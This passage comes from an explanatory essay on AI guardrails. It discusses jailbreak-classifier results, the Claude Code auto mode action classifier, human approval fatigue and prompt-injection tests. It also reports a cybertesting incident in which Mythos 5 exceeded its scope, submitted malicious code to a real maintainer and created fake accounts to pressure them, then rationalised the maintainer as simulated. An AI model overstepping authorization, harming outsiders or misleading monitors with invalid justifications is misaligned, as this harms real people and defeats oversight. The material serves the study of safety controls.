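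The researchers set the thresholds by refusal rate, and in most comparisons they chose the score at which a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. A hospital that followed this method would block the riskiest 1 in 1,000 of its usual patches without knowing whether the patches at the cut-off had a 2% or a 60% chance of causing an outage.

Anthropic measured false passes by paying people to attack the system. The attackers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

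| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

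The savings are impressive, but there is only weak evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break. If it were as easy to break as the one above it, there would still be about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The counts also depend on the attackers' skill and persistence, so they aren't false-pass rates. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe on its own missed about 1.4% of attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to get past it.

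Paid attackers found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table. Experts outside the paid programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### A classifier that checks actions

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each consequential step, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks these steps in the user's place. It is meant to block actions like one in the company's incident log, where a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

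Its harm event is closer to the agent exceeding what the user authorized than to something breaking. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as deleting data irreversibly, switching off logging or sending code to an outside service. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a dangerous command. But it doesn't see the results of commands either, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

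The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about anything the first flags and can release it.

| | False blocks (10,000 real commands) | False passes (52 real overeager actions) | False passes (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only turn blocks into passes, so it reduces false blocks but increases false passes. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous (an invented rate). The first stage alone would let 7 dangerous actions through and block about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would let 17 dangerous actions through and block about 400 harmless ones. This is probably a good trade for a programmer's own files, but it might not be for a hospital's server. Anthropic advises against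 replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, so a better forecast of what the command would do wouldn't have prevented those misses.

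Anthropic gives no overall figure for the running cost. The first stage produces a single token, a small unit of text, and the second mostly reuses the input stored from the first. In August 2026, the company said the overhead was a small number of tokens per action and stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for them.

### Compared with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one approval request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

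The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If people like them had reviewed everything the classifier passed, they would have caught about 5% of its misses. The testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, so a hospital administrator would probably be more careful. Still, this is a bad sign for any veto that falls back on a person who approves requests all day.

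Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

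In another test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts worked against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked against the same models without auto mode, so the models themselves were already resisting nearly all the attacks. A check could help more with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access. In OpenAI's automatic review mode, 5.8% succeeded.

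### Unfamiliar cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to clean up "the stale jobs" when other people's jobs have similar names. The researchers wrote 128 such requests, decided in advance which jobs, files or services the agent was allowed to touch, and examined the agent's 253 attempts to change something.

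Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions, partly because more than a third of all actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can normally review and reverse them. In these tests, some of those files controlled the jobs and stored objects. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited the file instead. It wasn't trying to evade the check, but all 51 unauthorized edits went through. A harness like the one Lu and Bengio describe has the same weakness, since a predictor can't veto an action that the harness never sends it.

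The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it did evaluate. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorized actions (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%), so it was slightly more likely to block an action that was allowed. On these tasks as a whole, blocking 3 actions in 10 at random would have worked about as well.

Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a different mix of cases. Another model, Claude Opus, decided which actions counted as unauthorized, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The classifier has also changed since. But the results show how little a veto's decision means without knowing where the proposals come from:

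| Source of proposals | Chance that a passed action is unauthorized | Chance that a blocked action is unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's error rates, 1 in 1,000 proposals dangerous | 0.02% | 17% |
| Anthropic's error rates, 1 in 100 proposals dangerous | 0.2% | 68% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier saw | 58% | 55% |

The first two rows combine Anthropic's measured error rates with invented rates of danger. The third comes directly from the counts by Ji and colleagues, in which 57% of the actions were unauthorized to begin with, so the user could learn almost nothing from a pass.

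A calibrated predictor would give many of the ambiguous actions a probability of around 50% and most everyday ones a probability close to zero. None of these tests checks for that, because they only count right and wrong decisions at one threshold. A classifier can do well on them even if its scores don't correspond to real probabilities. Checking calibration would take many actions with known outcomes for each new kind of work, and real cases of harm are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

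The classifier blocked a larger share of actions when the stakes were higher, but it wasn't much more accurate. Ji and colleagues found that for actions on shared or production systems, false blocks rose from 9% to 35%, while false passes fell only from 88% to 75%. Stricter rules alone are unlikely to fix this, because the classifier can't reliably identify which actions the user intended.

### A model that called its own attack harmful

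In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press them to accept it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

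Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs during UK AISI's cybertesting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally guard against misuse for hacking, so this wasn't a failure of a veto.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was submitted and removed wording that described the project's maintainer as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and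 the attack.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays when the researchers added a section telling it not to. Five other models also frequently continued an attack that they called harmful when asked. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, so it might behave differently elsewhere.

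These results give some support to separating judgement from action. The same network could often identify the harm when asked about it, even though it went ahead when it had a task to finish. In the replays, the answer had no effect on the action. With a veto, the network would have been asked before the code was submitted, and a "yes" would have blocked the submission, which would have stopped many of these attacks.

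The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed the model to finish its tasks. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, but many real projects use one too. If the researchers are right, this also supports Bengio's rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. The evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't have the details of the training.

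But judgement was much less reliable with fewer clarifications. During the incident, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas" in its notes, and a veto that relied on those notes might have made the same mistake. When the researchers asked after every turn, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on, even though in 18 of 25 replays another model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. This is a reason to keep the veto's judgement separate from the agent's growing record of its own reasoning, as auto mode does. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that an agent's invalid justifications can lead a monitor to overlook harmful behaviour.

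The results also depended on the wording of the question. Most models readily answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A consistent predictor that gives a high probability of harming a real person should also give a high probability that the person exists.

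The replays also can't show whether such a veto would be usable. The target was a real person every time, so a model that called every action harmful would have had a perfect score. Most security testing consists of attacking targets that really are part of the exercise, and nobody measured how often these models would wrongly object to those attacks.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, its most common stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5, which tried in only 1% of runs, mostly held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope. A veto would matter more for a model like Mythos 5, but such a model might treat the veto as another practical obstacle and try to get around it.

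### What LawZero has built

No one can make such measurements of Scientist AI yet. LawZero's statement on the 2026 safety argument still describes the guardrail in the future tense, and the first demonstrations are due in 2027. LawZero's publications so far are mainly about theory and how existing networks behave. One paper on its list, for example, discusses whether a network could detect from the kind of noise added to its internal signals that it is in training. The closest thing to a test of the veto itself is still the simulation with exploding slot machines, which is older than LawZero.

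According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, LawZero first wants to build a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, and it hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere. It might build a new model later. If the guardrail is a fine-tuned language model, as in the 2025 plan, it will lack some of the full design's protection.

A predictor used as a guardrail may also cost far more to run than current vetoes. Anthropic's cheapest system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a classifier made from a smaller model, and runs the classifier on only about one exchange in eighteen. A guardrail that has to match the agent's ability can't rely on a smaller model, and slow forecasts would add to the cost.
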